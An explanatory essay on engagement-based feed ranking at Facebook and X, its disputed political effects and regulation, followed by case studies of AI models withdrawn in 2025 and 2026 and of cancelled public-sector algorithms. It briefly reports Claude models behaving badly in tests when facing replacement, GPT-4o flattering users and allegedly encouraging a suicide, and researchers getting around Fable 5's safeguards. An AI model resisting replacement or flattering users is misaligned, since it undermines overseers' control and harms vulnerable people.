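| Score | | | 0.70 | | 1.50 |

This user would respond to the photo more often, with 25 actions per hundred such posts compared with 14 for the attack. The attack still ranks first because a comment counts as much as 30 likes, and the formula gives friendly and furious comments the same weight. With these probabilities, the photo would rank first only if a comment's weight fell below about 3.3.

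According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the real system used more than 10,000 variables, and a typical post scored a few hundred points. But the weights were still numbers that an engineer could edit.

### From newest first to most engaging

Facebook's main list of posts, the News Feed, was once in chronological order. In 2009 the company added the like button and made a feed sorted by popularity the default. The Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?* quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who pointed out that the button got users to filter the feed for one another without realising it. Twitter, now called X, and Instagram, which Facebook owns, began ranking their feeds in 2016.

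*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook treated an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, one employee warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that "love" did far more to promote posts because people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". That is a fair point about the feed as a whole, though the proportions may have differed for political posts. Facebook later cut the angry face's weight to zero.

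Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* traces the next change to late 2017, when people were commenting, liking and resharing less. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was bad for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

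A second reason, according to internal memos, was the fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. They also showed that the change had worked by the company's own measure, because the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

### What Facebook's staff knew

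Most of what outsiders know about the effects of the 2018 change comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to Congress in 2021. Some warnings came before the change. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes a 2016 presentation by a company researcher, who found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site and attributed the groups' growth to Facebook's own algorithms.

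Signs of trouble appeared within months of the 2018 change. That summer, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative, and that the team attributed this to the new ranking.

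Peretti and the parties had their own reasons to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a party may find it easier to blame an algorithm than to defend its attacks. But Facebook's data scientists found in the company's records that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new weights favoured.

A Facebook team led by Anna Stepanov proposed several remedies. One was to limit "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Another was to stop raising a post's score when the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Facebook made this second change for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. When Stepanov suggested extending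 it to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But she told colleagues that the company would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with its measure of interactions.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe an experiment that shows the trade-off more clearly. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and trained a model to predict which ones they would call bad. Moving those posts down the feed meant users saw fewer of them, but people then opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in place but did not reduce use, and the company approved it.

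This resembles Collingridge's hedging circle, in which planners judge how bad a mistake is only by how far it leaves demand unmet. Unlike the planners in his example, Facebook's staff noticed the harm, but a proposal to reduce it still had to pass a test that counted lost engagement.

After the November 2020 presidential election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream news became more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

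Facebook disputed the general picture. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. In 2021, Fortune (2021) reported, the company objected that a "curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions. Selection is a real problem, because employees write more memos about things that are going wrong. The documents are good evidence of what the staff believed and which proposals managers turned down, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed politics in Poland or anywhere else.

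### Why a number is hard to change

Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and the company can show more advertisements to people who spend more time on the site. However, revenue doesn't always fall when users engage less. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, revealed that in February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned off nearly all ranking for 0.05 percent of users, or roughly a million people. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) points out that these users engaged less and hid 50 percent more posts, yet Facebook made more money from them because they saw more advertisements. They probably had to scroll further to find anything they liked. The company's fear was therefore that annoyed users might leave in the longer term.

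A similar conflict came up in the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. *Getting people to share more with their friends isn’t always worthwhile*, a report from the trial, describes an experiment from a 2021 presentation in which users shared more original posts but spent less time on the app. The commission's lawyer argued that this was bad for Facebook because it could show users fewer advertisements. A Facebook executive replied that people also opened the app less often, which might mean they were missing posts they cared about more. Use can fall because a feed has become less compulsive or because it has become less useful, and the company's main measures do not distinguish between the two.

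Competition makes it hard for one company to act alone. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that when researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in 2020, the users spent 36 percent more time on TikTok and 20 percent more on YouTube. A company that made its feed less absorbing would therefore lose users to rivals with feeds at least as absorbing as its original one, and society might gain little. DuPont faced a similar problem with CFCs and preferred a treaty that also bound its competitors.

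Publishers and politicians had adapted to the ranking, so each change to it hurt some of them. Topix, a site for local news and discussion, lost 53 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Those with political influence could make such changes harder. Republican leaders complained to Facebook's executives in June 2018. People inside the company told Roose and colleagues that its policy staff later restricted a tool for demoting posts that provoke hateful comments, because it would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Rosen denied that political concerns had limited the tool's use.

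Users also adapt to ranking. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote a Facebook employee's presentation from May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?". The employee argued that ranking leaves almost no downside to adding a friend, because the software will hide that person's posts if they are dull. People therefore collect friends they care little about. If Facebook then returned to a chronological feed, posts from all those acquaintances would fill it, and the feed would seem worse than it did before ranking began. A person who dislikes the result can leave, but their friends stay behind, and a new network with few members has little to offer, as in Arthur's model of increasing returns.

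All this makes ranking entrenched, but it may not be locked in, since a technology is locked in only if most people would prefer a change. The same employee wrote that use drops at once wherever Facebook disables ranking, and that people like ranked feeds better. It is easier to argue that people would prefer different weights. Users in the "bad for the world" experiment had identified the posts they thought harmful, yet they opened Facebook less when it showed them fewer of those posts. Their answers conflicted with their behaviour, and Facebook gave more weight to their behaviour.

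### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest independent test took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta. *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) reports around 40,000 volunteers. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, and the rest kept the usual ranking.

*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform each day than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed 37 percent more. Removing the ranking therefore cut use by about a fifth. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw 43 percent fewer uncivil posts, but 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content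 from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Two related experiments also left attitudes unchanged. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 31 percent, but it also removed a good deal of reliable news, and participants ended up knowing less about current events. Limiting reshares, as Facebook's data scientists had wanted, might therefore have left users less informed. In the other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude.

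During the 2020 experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, so the chronological feed was not compared with the usual ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used other data from Meta to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent around that time. The emergency changes may therefore explain much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one. The estimate is rough because the dates do not match exactly and Bagchi and colleagues define untrustworthy sources differently. The changes cast less doubt on the finding about attitudes, although a calmer ranked feed would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

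Courthouse News reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said the researchers had not widely discussed the emergency changes, although Facebook had announced them publicly. Meta said it had been open about them.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment on X that did not need the platform's permission. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged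 posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. They did not test whether the changes outlasted the week's treatment, so the comparison applies only to their size. The margins of error were also wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts.

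The treatment had no statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. This suggests a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. But an experiment with about 1,200 people is too small to rule out a loss of one or two percent. A company with a billion users would easily detect a loss of that size and might well refuse to accept it.

The 2020 researchers had mostly studied people who were already used to a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied switches in both directions between ranked and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent of them had used the ranked feed, which was the default.

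Turning on the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. For example, people who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning off the ranked feed had no significant effect on opinions. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

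Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from news organisations. People new to the ranked feed began to follow some of those activists, and people who left it kept following the same accounts. If this is right, it also explains why the 2020 experiment found no political effect, because the ranking had shaped which accounts the participants followed years before, and three months without it did not undo those choices.

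The evidence that the effects persist is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues compared newcomers to the ranked feed with long-standing users who left it. They did not switch the feed on and then off for the same people before asking their opinions. The two groups had originally chosen different settings, and although adjusting for age, education and other traits did not remove the difference, the groups could differ in ways that were not measured.

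The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from users' chronological feeds. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, newcomers had a share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds that was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched, because of the accounts the newcomers had started to follow. Users who switched back would keep seeing those posts unless they unfollowed the accounts. It is unknown whether the changed opinions would also last.

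### Why the evidence is still disputed

Ranking has been in mass use for more than fifteen years, but researchers still disagree about whether it makes people more hostile or misinformed, partly because the companies hold the data. The companies do not announce most changes to their ranking, so outside researchers may not know which version a study's participants were using. Bagchi and colleagues note that X and Reddit have restricted access to their data and that Facebook has not updated one important dataset since 2022. Even researchers with good access disagree. One of the 2020 teams concluded that Facebook's ranking increases political segregation in news. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, argued that the evidence suggested the ranking did not increase segregation overall.

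A more basic difficulty is that these experiments change individuals' feeds, while much of the suspected harm affects everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engagement-based ranking makes people 2 degrees colder towards their opponents through the posts they see, and a further 10 degrees colder because parties and newspapers have become more aggressive to rank higher. A volunteer who switches to a chronological feed escapes the first effect but still lives among the same parties, newspapers and friends. The experiment would therefore detect only 2 of the 12 degrees. It would find the same 2 degrees if parties and newspapers had not changed, so it cannot show whether the wider effect exists.

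Research on lead had a similar problem, because Kehoe's unexposed subjects had lead in their bodies too. Scientists could eventually measure the lead in old ice and ancient bones, but there is no equivalent record of what politics in the 2020s would have been like without ranked feeds.

Having people leave a platform removes more of its influence than changing how it ranks posts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Political polarization fell and people reported feeling somewhat better, but they also knew less about the news. Because the experiment removed all of Facebook, it cannot show how much the ranking contributed to these effects.

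Sceptics argue that the harm may be small. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation makes up a tiny part of what people see on social media and that few Americans share it. The experiments partly support this view, since every measured effect on attitudes was small or absent. They do not show whether ranking has changed what politicians and publishers produce, and the leaked documents suggest that this effect may be larger.

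### Laws, trials and age limits

Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, meaning predictions from a person's data. The platforms may keep the personalised feed as the default. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed after they had chosen another, and ordered Meta to preserve their choice. Offering another feed has a limited effect if most people never choose it. X offered Americans a chronological feed in 2023, but three quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were still using the default.

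The European Commission, which enforces the law on the largest platforms, has since turned to the design of the apps. In July 2026 it provisionally concluded that Facebook and Instagram break the law through addictive features, after a similar provisional conclusion about TikTok in February. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists features including endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, notifications and personalised recommendations. NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026) reports that Meta must change key features or risk a fine of billions of euros. The Commission's action goes further than the rule about offering a choice, because it could force a change in what users get by default. But the Commission must first hear Meta's defence and make a final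 decision, which the company could challenge in court.

The act may also help researchers. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

In the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law, some states have concentrated on children. In 2024 California and New York passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed", roughly one that selects posts using the user's data. Technology companies argue that the Constitution protects the ordering of posts as speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law, which requires platforms to start checking users' ages in 2027. These laws come closest to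 changing the default ranking, but only for users whom a platform identifies as minors.

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue them have challenged the design of the apps instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. These amounts are tiny beside Meta's revenue, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and if many succeed, they could make pursuing engagement expensive enough for the company to reconsider it. Jurors have to decide only whether a design harmed one person or broke a particular law, so they can award damages without first settling how ranking affects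 society.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. By the following month, platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The law does not require platforms to change the feed that everyone else sees. It may make such a change less urgent, because the young users who attract the most political concern are no longer supposed to have accounts.

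None of these measures has replaced engagement-based ranking as the default for adults on a large platform. The changes that reached everyone's feed came from the companies, which could also reverse them. In 2021 Facebook began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would show people more political content again.

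## AI models withdrawn from their users, 2025 and 2026

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change or withdraw it. People reach it through an app or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. Like Facebook's ranking, a hosted model should be easy to correct, since one company can switch it off for everyone within minutes. Withdrawing a model mostly hurts the people who have come to rely on it, and four withdrawals between August 2025 and June 2026 give some idea of how much.

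People who depend on one model are used to how it answers, or have adapted their instructions and software to it, so they lose something when it is withdrawn, even if the same company offers a better one. Customers who depend on one provider can switch between its models, but contracts, security approvals or the way their systems are built would make it hard to move to another company. An organisation that depends on this kind of AI in general could no longer do its work without it, whoever supplied it. Withdrawing one model reveals little about the other two kinds of dependence if a similar model is available the same evening.

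### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for more than a year most conversations on ChatGPT, its chat service, used that model. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. OpenAI made the change because it wanted a single system that would choose a suitable model for each question, so that users would not have to, and not because a regulator or court had asked it to.

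Users protested at once. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. It restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly removing models people used in their work was a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o again.

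Most of the protesters missed something other than capability, since they already had a newer and generally more capable model. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and found the same two attachments, to a tool built into people's work and to something like a companion. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest. These posts come from the most attached users, though, so they can't show how common the attachment was.

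In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

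The warmth that users missed in GPT-4o was also suspected of being dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model within days because it made the model flatter and agree with users too readily. In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and helped him plan his suicide. Seven more lawsuits in November, four of them over suicides, alleged that OpenAI had rushed the model's release despite internal warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death.

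If the allegations are even partly right, the August protest prolonged the use of a model that was harming some of its users. OpenAI could have kept to its decision to withdraw the model without technical difficulty, but it gave way to paying customers who complained loudly and could leave. Facebook similarly kept the ranking that people responded to instead of the one they said was better for the world.

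OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, it gave users 15 days' notice that the model would be withdrawn on 13 February. It said that newer models now had a warmer style and settings for tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. OpenAI did not specify which users it was counting, but only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. If it counted everyone and one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. Some of the most attached users may also have left ChatGPT by then and so not been counted. Even so, most people who could have kept using GPT-4o had evidently stopped within six months, which suggests that dependence on one model fades if users have time and a similar replacement.

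*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who refused to accept the replacement and tried to recreate the model for themselves before it disappeared. This was possible partly because OpenAI had retired GPT-4o only from its own app and still let developers use it through the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also treated organisations more gently than individuals, offering business and education customers some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work to new ones (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

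### Why a retired model can come back

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the model. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and a provider can keep them after it stops offering the model.

Storing a model's file costs far less than keeping the model in service. In an invented example, a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, so its file is 2,000 gigabytes and costs $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. To answer questions quickly, the provider has to hold all the weights in the memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 140 gigabytes and costs $3 an hour, a set of 16 costs about $35,000 a month, whether one person uses the model or thousands do. The difference in cost explains why a company might retire a model that few people choose but still be willing to store it indefinitely.

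In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value a particular model, researchers may want to study old ones, some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and the models' own welfare might conceivably matter. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers.

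A promise to preserve a model's weights keeps the decision to retire it corrigible in Collingridge's sense, because the company can bring the model back. If the company deleted the weights, it could not recreate the model exactly, because training includes random steps and the company might no longer have the same data and software. Preserving the weights lets a company retire a suspect model early and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong.

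Only the company can bring back a withdrawn model. Anthropic promised to store its models, which does not oblige it to offer them to anyone. An app's answers also depend on more than the model's weights. If the provider's hidden instructions, safety filters or memory of past conversations have changed, a restored model may not behave quite as people remember.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

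Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

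The government used its export control powers, which Congress had designed for something else. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American export controls cover technology as well as goods, and that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never before controlled access to an AI model this way.

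This power applies most clearly to a model's weights, but people who use a hosted model never receive the weights, and Rozenshtein doubts that remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. Anthropic obeyed the order, so nobody had to settle the question. Officials in 2026 stopped a product worldwide in an evening, on a legal basis they did not publish, whereas the surgeon general in 1925 had no power to forbid leaded gasoline.

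The two sides disagreed about what the danger was. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the order "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

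Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed nothing special. Fable 5 had identified several software weaknesses and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and reported that all eight could write the same demonstration. One of the eight, Kimi K2.7, came from a Chinese company that the order could not have reached.

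Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim was specific enough for rivals and officials to check, and the government lifted the order after the company added one new filter. The order was probably close to a false alarm as a response to that technique. It is harder to judge as a precaution against worse ones, because Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a way to defeat all of a model's safeguards at once.

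Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others blamed Anthropic for the order because the company had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a government will eventually believe a firm that keeps calling its product a munition.

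On 26 June, according to Tech Policy Press, the commerce secretary allowed a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly 19 days after its withdrawal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

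Nobody has published the total cost of the interruption. It was probably small for most users, because Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best model until that week. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that switching to Opus 4.8 or another company's model would keep work going but might require a business to repeat its compliance checks. Some burdens remained after the models returned. The new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

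Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had built anything around it. The order was therefore about the mildest possible test of dependence on a single model. Withdrawing the model was easy partly because it was new, as Collingridge would have predicted. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would have been much more disruptive, even if it took no longer to carry out.

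The threat of another withdrawal may affect customers more than the first one did. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's framework for the most advanced models is "voluntary" in name only. Officials reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public does not know which models it covers, who can see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A business that uses one of these models therefore has little basis for estimating how likely it is to lose access or how much to spend on a substitute.

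### The order to remove Claude from the US government

In February 2026 the government tried to remove all of Anthropic's products from federal use. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted the contracts to allow "all lawful uses". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree, but it refused.

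On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both posts. It also describes a memorandum of 5 March that gave the department's offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Claude from all systems and networks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later appeals court opinion, dates the memorandum to 6 March and adds that the department wanted the products out "as soon as practical".

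Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the General Services Administration withdrew it from a service that supplies AI to other agencies. The Treasury removed it within a week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives. By late March, according to FedScoop, Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its models, while ten more had contracts or used the models through other companies.

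This speed suggests that most civilian agencies did not depend heavily on Anthropic, though it could also mean that they accepted the disruption because the president ordered it. The court record contains the agencies' instructions to staff but little about how their work was affected.

The military got longer to stop using Claude because the model was already embedded in its platforms, PBS reports. GigaLaw's *Trump Orders U.S. Agencies to Stop Using Anthropic's Products* warned that the order could greatly complicate intelligence analysis and defence work. The court's record shows that replacement is slow because cloud companies and the department test the security and behaviour of each new model before anyone may use it in operations. Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance. Contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government, and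 their trade associations told the court that the contractors would have to re-engineer some of these products to keep their contracts.

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, but at the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use a wartime production law to compel the company to supply it. On 4 March, the day after he signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using an early version of Mythos. Officials would have had less reason to keep negotiating with Anthropic if they could easily have done without it.

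The department justified the ban partly by the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could do neither. The company supplies a fixed copy of the model to run on systems it cannot access, and it cannot see the questions people ask. This protects the military from a sudden withdrawal like those of GPT-4o and Fable 5. But if Anthropic discovered a serious flaw, it could not fix or switch off the military's copy. It would have to persuade the department to test and install a new model.

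The litigation was split between two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, the ban on contractors, and one of the designations on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Her injunction left the department free to change suppliers lawfully. On 27 August, she ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the government had complied with her injunction for five months without showing that this had done any harm.

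The federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the other designation, refused to suspend it on 8 April, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces in part. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, a ruling reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

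After the two rulings, the department could exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the government could not enforce the wider ban. Lin's injunction removed much of the pressure to finish the 180-day phase-out on time, while the surviving designation gave the department a reason to continue it. It therefore remains unclear whether 180 days would have been enough.

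The costs are just as uncertain. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it was suing the government and had a reason to estimate high. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. The government did not publish an estimate of what replacing Claude would cost, so there is no figure for the control cost, which Collingridge would have asked about first.

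| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude in US agencies, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Commerce Department | The president and the secretary of war |
| Notice | None | 15 days | Hours | None for most agencies, about six months for the military |
| Time until reversal | A day or so to the decision | Not reversed | Nearly 19 days | Courts blocked part of it after 27 days |
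| Nearest substitute | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Other companies' models |
| Dependence it tested | On one model | On one model | On one model, barely | On one provider |

These withdrawals did not test how much users depend on this kind of AI in general, because everyone who lost one model could use another. Even Hegseth, in his order, promised the military a transition to a "more patriotic service". The closest evidence comes from an earlier period, when public bodies dropped automated systems and often had people do the work again.

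### Systems that public bodies cancelled before 2023

Before chatbots became common, governments used simpler software to detect fraud, score risks and make decisions about individuals. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues found 61 such systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was the agency's own doubt that the system worked. Protests, press investigations and lawsuits also contributed in many cases, and several of these factors often combined.

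The study shows that governments can abandon automated systems, but not how likely they are to do so, because no one knows how many systems were in use. An agency that quietly stopped using one would also have been hard to find. Both the study's list of 61 abandoned systems and the list of 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and colleagues collected began with cases that had already attracted attention.

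Bad systems stayed in use for anywhere from a few days to several years. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a formula to set grades for pupils whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic. It withdrew the results four days after publishing them and used teachers' assessments instead. In Michigan, software for detecting unemployment fraud ran with little human review from 2013 to 2015 and wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared people's average income with their welfare payments and demanded money back, lasted from 2015 to 2019. The government later agreed to refund 721 million Australian dollars.

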